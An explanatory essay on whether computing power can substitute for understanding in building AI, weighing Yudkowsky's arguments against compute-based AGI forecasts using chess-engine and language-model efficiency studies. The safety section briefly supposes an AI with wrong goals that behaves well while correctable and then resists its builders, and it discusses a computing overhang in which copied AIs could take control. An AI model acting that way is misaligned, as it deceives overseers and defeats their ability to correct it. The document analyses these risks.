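# Computing power as a substitute for understanding, and the rejection of compute-based AGI forecasts

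## What are the two positions, and who held them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that better computers make dangerous AI easier to build, because the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to produce it. He has also argued that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the power of computers with that of brains. Forecasters have tried this since at least the 1980s, and Yudkowsky thinks their dates deserve no weight.

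These views seem hard to reconcile. If more computing power steadily brings dangerous AI closer, a chart of computing power should be of some use in estimating when it will arrive. Yet Yudkowsky advises people to disregard any date derived from such a chart.

He set out the link between computers and understanding in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He attacked brain comparisons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue between himself and the forecasters. Much of the tension between the two positions is already in the 2008 chapter, so a later change of mind doesn't explain it. He opens the chapter's section on hardware by complaining that outsiders talk about big computers because hardware progress is easy to measure, then claims in the next paragraph that better hardware reduces the understanding people need to build AI.

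### The vocabulary

In AI, "compute" means the number of calculations a computer performs. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 3.7 by 12.4 takes roughly one FLOP. Some figures for compute are rates, in FLOP per second, and others are totals for a whole job. The numbers get very large, so people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP per second is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold.

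Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. People in this debate mostly use the name more loosely, for the steady fall in the price of compute. If the price halves every eighteen months, as some versions of the law have it, compute gets about a thousand times cheaper in fifteen years. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), thought a halving every two and a half years was closer to the truth, which would make compute only 64 times cheaper over the same period.

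Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it lacks the breadth of an office clerk who can learn the accounts, answer an angry letter and plan a house move. One of the disputed forecasts has a slightly different target, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander thought this would probably take a system about as smart as a person, and Yudkowsky's dialogue treats the two targets as one. Many narrower systems working together might transform an economy, though, without any of them being an AGI.

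In this debate, "understanding" means what builders know about cognition and algorithms that helps them make AI. Yudkowsky sometimes calls it "knowledge". Understanding is like knowing some of the digits in a lock's code, and compute is like trying combinations. Someone who knows nothing about a four-digit code may have to try 10,000 combinations, while someone who knows two of the digits has to try at most 100. "Required compute" is the least compute with which people could build AGI at a given level of understanding. Nobody has measured it for any level, and much of the argument is over whether anyone can even estimate it.

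A paradigm is a broad way of building AI, and expertise in one may not help much in another. The chess programs of the 1980s belonged to a paradigm in which programmers specified by hand how the machine should search through possible moves. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Builders set these numbers by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges them in whichever direction reduces the program's errors.

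Scaling means improving a system by giving it more compute, parameters and data while keeping the method largely the same.

### Training a system and running it

Under the present paradigm, builders pay for compute to train a system, that is, to find good values for its parameters, and again every time somebody uses it. Engineers call this use inference, but this report calls it running. Training is roughly like a doctor's years of study and running is like her ten-minute consultation, in that most of the effort comes before she sees her first patient.

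Training a model can take far more computing power than running it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A supercomputer running continuously at 10^17 FLOP per second would finish that in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Alexander roughly estimated that the finished model could run on a machine perhaps ten times better than an average desktop, and that training it on such a machine would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

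A forecast that starts from how fast the brain computes starts from a rate, which bears most directly on what it would take to run a machine of similar ability. That rate doesn't by itself give the total computation needed to train one. When Alexander wrote, Japan already had a supercomputer about ten times faster than the speed that Ajeya Cotra, the most recent of the forecasters, had estimated for a human-level system, but nobody had such a system to run on it.

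Earlier forecasters overlooked the computation needed for training because, according to Yudkowsky, in 1988 there usually wasn't enough of it to be worth counting. Programmers wrote a chess program, perhaps played some trial games to decide what a knight should be worth against a bishop, and ran it. He recalls that even in 1999 he expected an AGI to learn a great deal, but to do so while thinking rather than in a separate phase beforehand. Since about 2024, developers have also improved answers by letting a finished system compute for longer before it replies, a practice known as test-time compute. A single figure for the computation needed to run a system now leaves out the choice its users can make about how long it computes.

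### The people

Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is named at the top of the August 2006 draft. The institute later became MIRI, and old papers now circulate under the new name. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, carries a MIRI heading, although its abstract describes the aims of the Singularity Institute. The institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can improve themselves far surpass human ability. That aim explains why Yudkowsky's claim about compute is about danger. He saw reasons why more compute would help people build an AI, but no obvious reason why it would help them make one safe.

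He had also made forecasts himself. In 1999, at nineteen, he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off, and he once had "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on a T-shirt at a science fiction convention. He reports both in the 2021 dialogue, the first with some reluctance.

Hans Moravec, the earliest of the forecasters Yudkowsky attacks, was a working roboticist. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), written at Stanford, he observed that computers had improved vastly over thirty years, but human performance in most areas was as elusive as ever. Yudkowsky read Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) at the age of twelve. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made his own comparison of computers with brains in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and Yudkowsky remembers questioning him from the audience at a talk in about 2004.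 Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of the two men's lines in the dialogue and labels his Moravec "imaginary", so the dialogue is good evidence of what he objected to but much weaker evidence of how Moravec or Kurzweil would have replied.

The third forecast came from Yudkowsky's own intellectual circle. Open Philanthropy is a large foundation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In 2022 Alexander put the foundation's funds at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety. In 2020 it asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when roughly human-level AI would arrive. She answered in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a 169-page draft. "TAI" is transformative AI, and a "biological anchor" is an estimate of required compute based on a brain, a human lifetime, the genome or evolution. In *Grokking Bioanchors*,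 the research group Epoch AI says her method treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which lets forecasters work with something measurable.

When Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* online in 2020, she warned that it might well contain errors, asked readers not to spread its key graphs on social media, and said it did not represent the foundation's institutional view. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives her argument to a character called "OpenPhil", who opens by saying that the foundation's leadership takes the report "Very Seriously". This is a little unfair to her caveats, though a foundation that spends on this scale can hardly avoid lending weight to a forecast it has commissioned. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's chief executive, wrote a summary of the report for general readers and later a reply to Yudkowsky.

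Two other people, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, criticised the 2021 dialogue. Christiano has a doctorate in computer science, had worked at OpenAI, and by 2022 was running a nonprofit devoted to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend. He had close ties to Cotra's report, which grew out of discussions with him and Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, when both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Alexander's review also identifies him as Cotra's fiancé. (Cotra wrote that her conclusions were her own and that the report should not be taken to represent either adviser's views.) Shulman argued in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that compute should have "pride of place" in forecasts of AI, because it had grown far more than the human labour going into the field.

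Calling the two sides a MIRI camp and an Open Philanthropy camp can be misleading. Shulman gave compute the leading role that Yudkowsky denied it, but he had been a visiting fellow at MIRI and was one of Yudkowsky's co-authors on the paper on long-term catastrophic risks.

Luke Muehlhauser is even harder to place. He ran the institute in 2012, when he and Anna Salamon wrote a paper on the intelligence explosion, and he later moved to Open Philanthropy. In the paper, they declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware progress determines software progress (Muehlhauser 2012). This doesn't contradict the 2008 chapter, since it only states what they were willing to assume, but it is much more guarded than Yudkowsky's picture of Moore's law steadily wearing down a barrier. Muehlhauser also read a draft of the 2021 dialogue and pressed Yudkowsky to acknowledge his 1999 forecast.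 It is fair to group these people into camps by where they worked, but the grouping is a poor guide to what any of them thought about compute.

The dispute goes back to 1988, when Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. Kurzweil published his essay in 2001, and Yudkowsky published his chapter in 2008. In September 2020 Cotra posted her report, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and Yudkowsky attacked it the next year. In February 2026 Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten and asked how Cotra could have been right about so many of her premises and still, in his view, have put the date about twenty years too late.

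## Why would more computing power let people build AI with less understanding?

In a few paragraphs of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argues that "the better the computing hardware, the less understanding you need to build an AI." He calls the idea that big computers are what makes AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption". People who accept it tend to ask what the minimum hardware for AI is, as though there were a single figure. He thinks they should ask how much researchers need to understand, given the hardware they have.

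On this view, a team that knew very little about intelligence might still build AI with a colossal computer, though a modest one might be enough for a team that knew a great deal. Better computers therefore give a chance to teams that would otherwise have known too little, but people still have to build the AI.

His extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. Animals varied by chance, the ones that reproduced most passed on their variations, and after hundreds of millions of years some of their descendants could do algebra. Yudkowsky thinks this took a "ridiculous" amount of computation. (Some forecasters go further and use evolution to set an upper limit on required compute.)

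A builder who understands intelligence thoroughly is at the opposite extreme. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says he is confident that such a builder could match the human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can't do many steps one after another in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by using a huge number of neurons at once. A fast enough chip can do the jobs of a thousand slow processors in turn, but the slow processors can't always match the chip, because some jobs can't start until another has finished. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires, though this is only weak evidence that its software is wasteful too.

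The evidence for one of these two extremes is much stronger than for the other. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, but only argument supports the idea that a mind could use less computing power than the brain.

### How computation takes the place of knowledge

In the chapter, Yudkowsky mentions brute force and combining poorly understood techniques as ways to substitute computing power for understanding. Easy trial and error has a similar effect, as does learning from data, and the builders of today's neural networks rely heavily on both.

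Brute force means trying every possibility. A programmer who knows only the rules of noughts and crosses can write a program that plays perfectly, since there are at most 362,880 orders in which the players can fill the nine squares, and a computer can check them all very quickly. The programmer doesn't need to have noticed, as a child who plays well has, that threatening two lines at once is a good way to win.

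This takes much more computation in harder games. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every continuation must do about 35 times as much work to search one move further ahead. On a computer a thousand times faster, it could search almost two moves further, one by each player. A programmer who knew which moves to ignore could get the same improvement on the old computer.

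Combining techniques can also spare people from having to understand them. Suppose an engineer has twenty mediocre programs for reading handwritten postcodes and doesn't know why any of them makes its mistakes. She can have a computer test every possible combination of them, a little over a million in all, and keep the one whose majority vote is most accurate. In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) feared that AI would come about in roughly this way, with researchers accumulating algorithms that work without deeply understanding the whole system. He compared this to natural selection, which also keeps whatever works.

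Trial and error becomes a serious alternative to theory once each trial is quick. Gradient descent sets a neural network's parameters through repeated adjustments, and someone has to choose how big those adjustments should be. If they are too small, training takes far too long, and if they are too big, they overshoot and may make the program worse. When a trial takes a minute, a programmer can test two hundred sizes in an afternoon and use the best. If each trial took a month, the same tests would take more than sixteen years, so she would need a theory to help her choose.

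Programmers can also let a machine learn from examples what they would otherwise have to work out and write down. In the 1990s, the builders of one speech-recognition system had a computer process hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University, so they didn't have to describe the sound of each word by hand. This method needs processing power, but it only helps where there are also enough examples to learn from.

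Sometimes people have good ideas but lack a computer powerful enough to use them. Danny Hillis, who designed a 1980s supercomputer called the Connection Machine, told Web of Stories that he built it partly to simulate many more neurons. He thought people already had very good ideas, in principle, about how to train such networks. His machine raised the number of neurons by a factor of perhaps 10,000, which he later estimated was still a thousand to a million times too few. If he is right, the outsiders who thought AI needed big computers were close to right, at least about neural networks. But he was speaking with hindsight, and his account doesn't rule out a cleverer method that would have worked on the machines of the time.

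Yudkowsky doubted that more computing power alone would make an AI much more intelligent. He imagined investors giving a promising prototype another $100 million, enough to pay for a thousand times as much computing power. He didn't expect the prototype to become a thousand times more intelligent, though he admitted that he couldn't do the calculation. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and humans have been to the Moon. He took this to suggest that software matters more than hardware, but also that a little more hardware can support much better software. Both inferences are weak because they rest on a single comparison in which the hardware and the software changed together.

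In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed better hardware among the things that could speed up AI, because it lets brute-force methods run faster, makes experiments with algorithms cheaper and helps researchers handle enormous datasets. But they didn't claim to know how much it would help, or even assume that a faster computer necessarily means faster "thought". They wanted to avoid telling a detailed story about the future, since a story with many probable steps can easily be improbable as a whole.

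### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Yudkowsky also put the argument as a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, which holds that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". He made it while discussing nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. He feared that nanotechnology would lead to extremely powerful computers, and that someone would then use one to build an AI by brute force. Even a government consortium that handled every other danger of nanotechnology perfectly might be undone by its computers, which would seem like one of its safest products.

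By 2021 he was calling the law a "serious-joke". Taken literally, it lowers the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world by ten points every fifteen years. This steady fall can steeply increase the number of people who meet the minimum. If the minimum starts at 145, about one person in 740 exceeds it. After twenty-two and a half years it would be 130, which about one person in 44 exceeds, so roughly seventeen times as many people could destroy the world.

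The steady drop in the joke is sensible, because exponential growth in computing power can reduce what people need to know at a constant rate. If somebody trying to open a combination lock gets a computer ten times faster, she can know one digit fewer and still open the lock in the same time. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold gain takes about five years, so the number of digits she needs to know falls by one every five years. Understanding doesn't come in digits, though, and nothing in the chapter justifies the figure of one IQ point. Yudkowsky seems to have taken the eighteen months from Moore's law and added the point for comic effect.

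IQ is also a poor measure of what he had in mind. In the sentence before the joke, he says that more computing power reduces the "minimum theoretical sophistication" needed to build AI, and a field can accumulate sophistication without anyone in it becoming smarter. An ordinary engineering student can solve problems that Archimedes couldn't have solved, because other people have written down the methods. Textbooks therefore lower the IQ a builder needs even when computers don't improve. The joke omits this, which makes the danger seem to depend on hardware alone.

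The law also can't be used to predict when the danger will arrive. Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that even if aliens guaranteed the law was true, we couldn't predict the date of the Earth's destruction, because we don't know what the minimum IQ is now. With the lock, we would know that the number of digits needed was falling, but not how long the code was or how many of its digits people had already worked out. He thinks we could still conclude that we had a serious problem and that it was getting worse. That is enough to justify starting work on the problem, but it doesn't help us decide whether the work has to be finished in five years or fifty.

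### Does it help with safety too?

The joke is about destroying the world, but the argument so far has only been about building AI. Yudkowsky connects the two with his claim that computing power helps much less with making AI safe. He was content for people to fail at both building AI and making it safe, or to succeed at both. He couldn't accept people building AI without making it safe, and he thought Moore's law made this easier. He added that "easier" did not mean "easy". He expected the first AI to take tremendous effort, because people willing to make that effort would build it before it became easy.

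The same shortcuts may not work for safety. Trial and error, for instance, depends on people being able to see that a trial has failed. When a chess program plays badly, it loses, and its author tries something else. An AI with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as its builders can correct it, then behave differently once it is powerful enough to resist them. By then, Yudkowsky argues, it may be too late to try something else.

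He illustrates the difficulty with a story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network also correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held back for testing, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A faster computer would have shortened the training but wouldn't have revealed the mistake. For that, the researchers needed someone to think of the weather, or photographs of tanks on sunny days or of trees without tanks on cloudy days.

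Yudkowsky also thought that the most powerful techniques were often the least suitable for safety. People had spent decades tweaking neural networks to improve them without thinking about long-term safety, and users had no idea how the networks reached their decisions. He dreaded ending up with mature, publicly available techniques that people could combine into an AI but couldn't make safe without redoing thirty years of work.

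Still, "no obvious reason" is a fairly modest phrase, and Yudkowsky's own chapter contains a counterexample. Engineers who want to be certain that a chip with 155 million transistors will work use a computer to help prove it. A person chooses the intermediate steps, one program fills in a formal proof, and a simpler program checks every line. People can't be trusted to check ten billion lines, but a computer can check them as reliably as it checks ten. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might use a similar method to keep its goals stable while rewriting its own code.

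Computing power can help with safety, but engineers can't use it in place of knowing what they want to prove. They can state exactly what it means for a chip to multiply two numbers correctly, but nobody can say as exactly what it means for an AI to be good for people. I think the asymmetry is that someone building an AI can use computation instead of understanding, while someone trying to make one safe mostly needs both.

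Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's chapter, pointed out a less direct benefit. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to his book *Superintelligence*, he observed that better hardware gave people personal computers and so the internet, where a community of people worried about AI could form. That community produced many of the ideas in *Superintelligence*. The example shows that faster computers have done some good, but it is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who was asking about further increases, because the next doubling of computing power won't repeat that benefit.

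A stronger objection is that safety researchers now need large computers themselves. To learn how a large neural network fails, they have to run it and sometimes train others for comparison. In 2008 Yudkowsky didn't expect "the good guys" to need the supercomputers of their day, because he expected them to succeed by understanding the problem. That was reasonable if they were going to design a safe AI from first principles, but it is much less convincing if they have to study opaque systems that other people have already built. Even so, the objection only shows that safety researchers need enough compute to keep up. If each new generation of systems is larger and harder to study, more compute for everybody could still leave these researchers further behind.

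### Computing overhang

Computing power may also be only a limited substitute for understanding, and Yudkowsky's colleagues worried about what would happen in that case. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) considered a case in which computers keep improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finally finds them, there will be plenty of cheap computing power to run the AI, a surplus they called a "computing overhang". People could copy the AI onto more machines until AIs outnumbered humans, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. They gave this as one of two reasons why control of the future might pass to machines quite suddenly, the other being that AIs might improve themselves.

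The idea of a large compute overhang fits rather awkwardly with Moore's Law of Mad Science. If compute easily makes up for a lack of understanding, somebody should be able to build a crude AI as soon as computers are barely big enough, which would leave little surplus compute. A large overhang requires years in which computers get faster but nobody knows how to build an AI with them. Someone who worries about both has to think that compute can replace some kinds of understanding, but that one or two missing ideas could still prevent anyone from building AI. That is possible, but it is a more complicated claim than either worry alone.

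Neural networks can produce a surplus without any such delay, because training one takes much more computation than running it. On the figures given earlier, a supercomputer that could train GPT-3 in twelve days could run hundreds or thousands of copies of it as soon as training finished. Copying GPT-3 wouldn't make it any cleverer, but the first people to train an AGI this way would probably have the hardware to run many copies of it.

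### From the wristwatch to the data centre

In 2008 Yudkowsky was skeptical of restricting computing power to make dangerous AI harder to build. He thought governments might control a few extremely expensive machines, but "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", and there were already computers in people's wristwatches and dishwashers. He compared the situation to a world in which cars and ships had run on enriched uranium before anybody thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People there would be safe only because nobody yet knew what else could be done with the fuel. He expected AI researchers to fight hard against restrictions on supercomputers, and he wouldn't campaign for such restrictions or put much effort into opposing them.

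He later changed his mind about the remedy. In a 2023 article he called for a moratorium on advanced AI, and according to the encyclopaedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was prepared to see states "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The change is less of a reversal than it looks. Someone who understands intelligence deeply might build an AI on a laptop, and inspectors would be unlikely to find her. The companies now building the most capable systems rely instead on computing power from buildings full of chips that use as much electricity as a town. In 2008 Yudkowsky could say that dangerous AI didn't require large, visible installations. As long as builders understand as little as they do now, they need such installations, which governments can at least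 see.

MIRI's 2025 proposals for an international agreement would cap the compute that anybody may use to train an AI, and would also restrict research into better algorithms. The second restriction follows from the same trade-off between computing power and understanding. Suppose a dangerous AI would take a thousand times more compute than the cap allows, and researchers halve that requirement every year by finding better algorithms. In about ten years, people could train the AI without breaking the cap. A ban on algorithm research alone would also fail, because people could make up for their lack of new ideas by building bigger computers.

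The restriction on compute would be easier to enforce than the one on algorithm research. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much power a building uses, but an idea for a better algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard until somebody tests it. Yudkowsky's long-standing objection, that nobody can chart how fast people learn, therefore still applies to half of the proposal. A cap on compute might delay progress, but the length of the delay would depend on how fast people kept learning.

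## Has computing power in fact replaced understanding?

People can partly test Yudkowsky's claim by running an old program on a new computer, with far more computing power than its programmers had, and seeing whether it catches up with a modern program. The result shows whether computing power can make up for everything programmers learned in between.

### Telling hardware from algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a lab needed 1,000 units of compute to train a program to pass an exam in 2020, and better methods had cut this to 250 units by 2022. That is fourfold algorithmic progress. If the lab also has ten times as much compute as in 2020, it can do as well as it could have with its 2020 methods and forty times the compute. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better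 algorithms since a base year, has grown fortyfold.

Researchers can often estimate how much compute a lab used, but they can't measure its ideas. They usually estimate how much extra compute alone should have improved the lab's systems, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, compares this to the way economists measure technology, as the growth left over after counting extra workers and machines. Researchers therefore also attribute to algorithms any gains from factors they leave out, such as cleaner training data.

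Algorithmic progress isn't quite the same as understanding. Someone who finds a better setting by trial and error has made algorithmic progress, even if she has no idea why it works. Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms comes from computing power used in earlier trials.

### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess suits this kind of test because people have written chess programs for decades and can easily measure how well they play. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good experiment to separate the gains from better software, from bigger computers, and from software adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches between an old program and a modern one. In the first, both would run on the old program's hardware, and the modern program's compute would be reduced until it only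 just won. In the second, the old program would run on modern hardware, and its compute would be increased until it caught up.

In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano used data from Hippke's tests to compare Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a program about twenty years newer. Modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. With modern hardware, winning would have cost well under a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware improved several times as much as software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

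But the 1995 level of play is an easy standard for a modern program. If the target is the 2015 level, software looks far more important, because it is practically impossible to scale the old programs up that far. The answer reverses with the target level of play, even though the two programs and the two decades of hardware are the same.

This happens because a chess program gains less from each successive doubling of its compute. In the discussion under Christiano's proposal, Hippke put the gain from a doubling at about 300 rating points for a program with very little compute, and only 30 points after ten more doublings. (A player who is 100 points stronger can expect to take about 64% of the points in a match.) An old program reaches a low standard while it is still improving quickly, so a modest increase in compute is enough to get it there. Near a high standard, it improves so slowly that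 even a hundred times more compute may hardly help.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter under the dialogue, put this into a rough formula. Suppose a program's rating is log(log(compute)) + t, where t is time and the t term represents steady improvements in software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to time, and with convenient units the rating becomes log(t) + t. Its rate of growth is 1/t + 1, where the compute term, 1/t, keeps shrinking and the software term stays at 1. Compute therefore contributes more to growth until t = 1, and software contributes more after that. Steiner ignored all the constants and said he was only guessing at how chess behaves, so the formula can't show when software overtook hardware, but it does explain why the answer might depend on the period.

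In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested a 1990s program on a modern server. He couldn't easily connect the versions of Fritz from that decade to today's testing software, so he used Rebel 6, another of the strongest programs of the period. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. About 200 times more compute had gained it only 274 of the 1,215 rating points it had been behind. Hardware therefore closed 23% of the gap, and software accounted for the other 77%. He estimated that over ten years, rather than twenty-five, compute accounted for about half of the improvement.

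Hippke also found that Stockfish could play about as well as Rebel on a modern machine while examining 800 times fewer positions per move. Christiano estimated that modern software was worth only 50 times as much compute at the 1995 standard. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different programs, but it suggests that the advantage of better software grows as hardware improves.

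Chess may be an unusually tidy case. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that a game with such a long history of steady improvement is bound to show slow, steady progress, whereas in other fields one breakthrough has made an impossible problem easy. Another pointed to the board game Go. KataGo, a modern Go program, can play at the level of a strong amateur on a single ordinary processor, even if it looks at only one line of play before each move. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters of computers. KataGo can play with so little compute because its neural network has already been trained with a great deal of it, which would have been impractical on the old hardware.

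Christiano chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that he could look only at the compute a program uses while playing. This made the experiment cleaner, but it left out training, where modern developers most obviously use computing power instead of working things out for themselves.

### When more compute stops helping

In the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Mark Xu suggested an explanation for results like these. Each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and above that range extra compute does little. An old algorithm and a new one perform similarly within the old one's range. The new one may use compute somewhat more efficiently, but much of its advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one has stopped.

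On this view, adding computing power to a given algorithm helps only up to a point, after which a new algorithm is needed to make use of more. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator in first gear helps up to perhaps fifteen miles an hour, and then the driver has to change gear.

Xu was responding to a challenge from Vanessa Kosoy. Shulman had argued that hardware explained more of AI's progress than software did, at least when measured in orders of magnitude. He cited the chess experiments and the effects of sudden hardware changes, such as the move to using graphics chips for general computation. Kosoy doubted that this claim would pass some obvious tests. She asked whether support vector machines, given the same training data, could match the best image classifiers with any reasonable amount of extra compute, or even with any amount at all. A support vector machine separates two groups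 of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and it was a leading method before large neural networks took over.

She also asked whether Eliza-style chatbots could compete with GPT-3. Eliza, from the 1960s, looked for patterns in what people typed and turned their words into questions. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Running it on a computer a billion times faster would make its replies quicker but no better.

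Xu can fit both examples into his model by saying that these methods have small ranges, but this concedes a good deal to Kosoy. If more compute does nothing for Eliza, somebody has to think of a better method before anyone can use the compute. Kosoy observed that compute can be the main driver of progress in Xu's model only if people reliably find a new algorithm soon after the hardware for it arrives. She thought this might be true, but she was more suspicious of the idea that performance would keep rising smoothly with compute as people moved between very different algorithms.

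Her objection is also a problem for effective compute. Xu wanted to convert later years' compute into an equivalent amount of 2020 compute, at an exchange rate that improved predictably over time. Kosoy replied that if 2020's algorithms stop improving at some point, only an astronomical amount of 2020 compute could match a later system, and we learn very little from the exchange rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020's methods. That is hundreds of billions of times the compute used to train GPT-3, and nobody can check his estimate.

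### What the measurements of neural networks say

Neural networks are a better test than Eliza, because they do improve over a very wide range of compute. In an early and influential study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train a network to classify images as well as AlexNet did in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). That is about 1.7 times less each year, a rate similar to many versions of Moore's law. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study for her rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be too slow. But AlexNet was an easy standard to match by 2019, and Fritz's example suggests that easy standards can make software look less important than it is.

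The estimates for language models are much larger. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions and at first couldn't account for most of it.

The researchers began with a small language model and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the inventions they tested made less than a twofold difference. Combining the inventions, including the replacement of the kind of network used before 2017, gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of them overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things the researchers hadn't tested, the total gain was about 76 times, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

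They found most of it by making the models bigger. The older networks, called LSTMs, read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back directly at all the earlier words. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

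The gap widens because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose that an old network halves its errors with each thousandfold increase in compute, that a new one does so with each hundredfold increase, and that they perform equally well with one unit each. When the new network has 100 units, the old one needs 1,000 to match it, so the new design has a tenfold advantage. When the new network has 10,000 units, the old one needs a million, so the advantage has grown to a hundredfold without any further new ideas. The real difference in rates is smaller, but on Gundlach and colleagues' figures the transformer's advantage still roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

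When they extended these trends to the amounts of compute that developers were using in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A further factor of 3.7 came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text, a mistake that wastes little compute in a small model and much more in a big one. All the changes together gave a gain of about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that came from these two changes, both of which become more valuable as compute grows.

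For anyone training a tiny model with 10^16 FLOP, algorithms had improved only about twentyfold. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from Moore's law over ten years at 32-fold, so cheaper chips would have helped that person more than better algorithms did. Algorithmic gains reached the thousands only for people with enormous computers.

These results don't fit neatly with the idea of compute as a replacement for understanding. The transformer was a real advance, and extra compute made it much more valuable. The transformer also made compute more valuable, since the same money spent on LSTMs would have achieved far less. A lab with only small computers might not have noticed how good the idea was. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms look worse than existing ones in small tests but would be better at larger scale.

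By the same figures, brute force might still have worked. If an LSTM needs 3,360 times more compute to match a 2023 language model, and that model took about 10^22 FLOP to train, an LSTM would have needed between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. That is more than a hundred times what GPT-3 took, which is extremely expensive but no longer absurd. In practice, an LSTM would have been slower as well as more expensive, because it processes words in order, which makes the work hard to split among thousands of chips.

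This conclusion depends on an extrapolation from very small models to ones that used many thousands of times more compute, and nobody knows whether LSTMs would have kept improving at the same rate. If Xu is right about ranges, they might have stopped improving. They might also have done better than expected, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that their total is sensitive to the LSTM's rate of improvement. That total also falls short of the 22,000 they set out to explain by a factor of 6.5.

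### Why the estimates disagree

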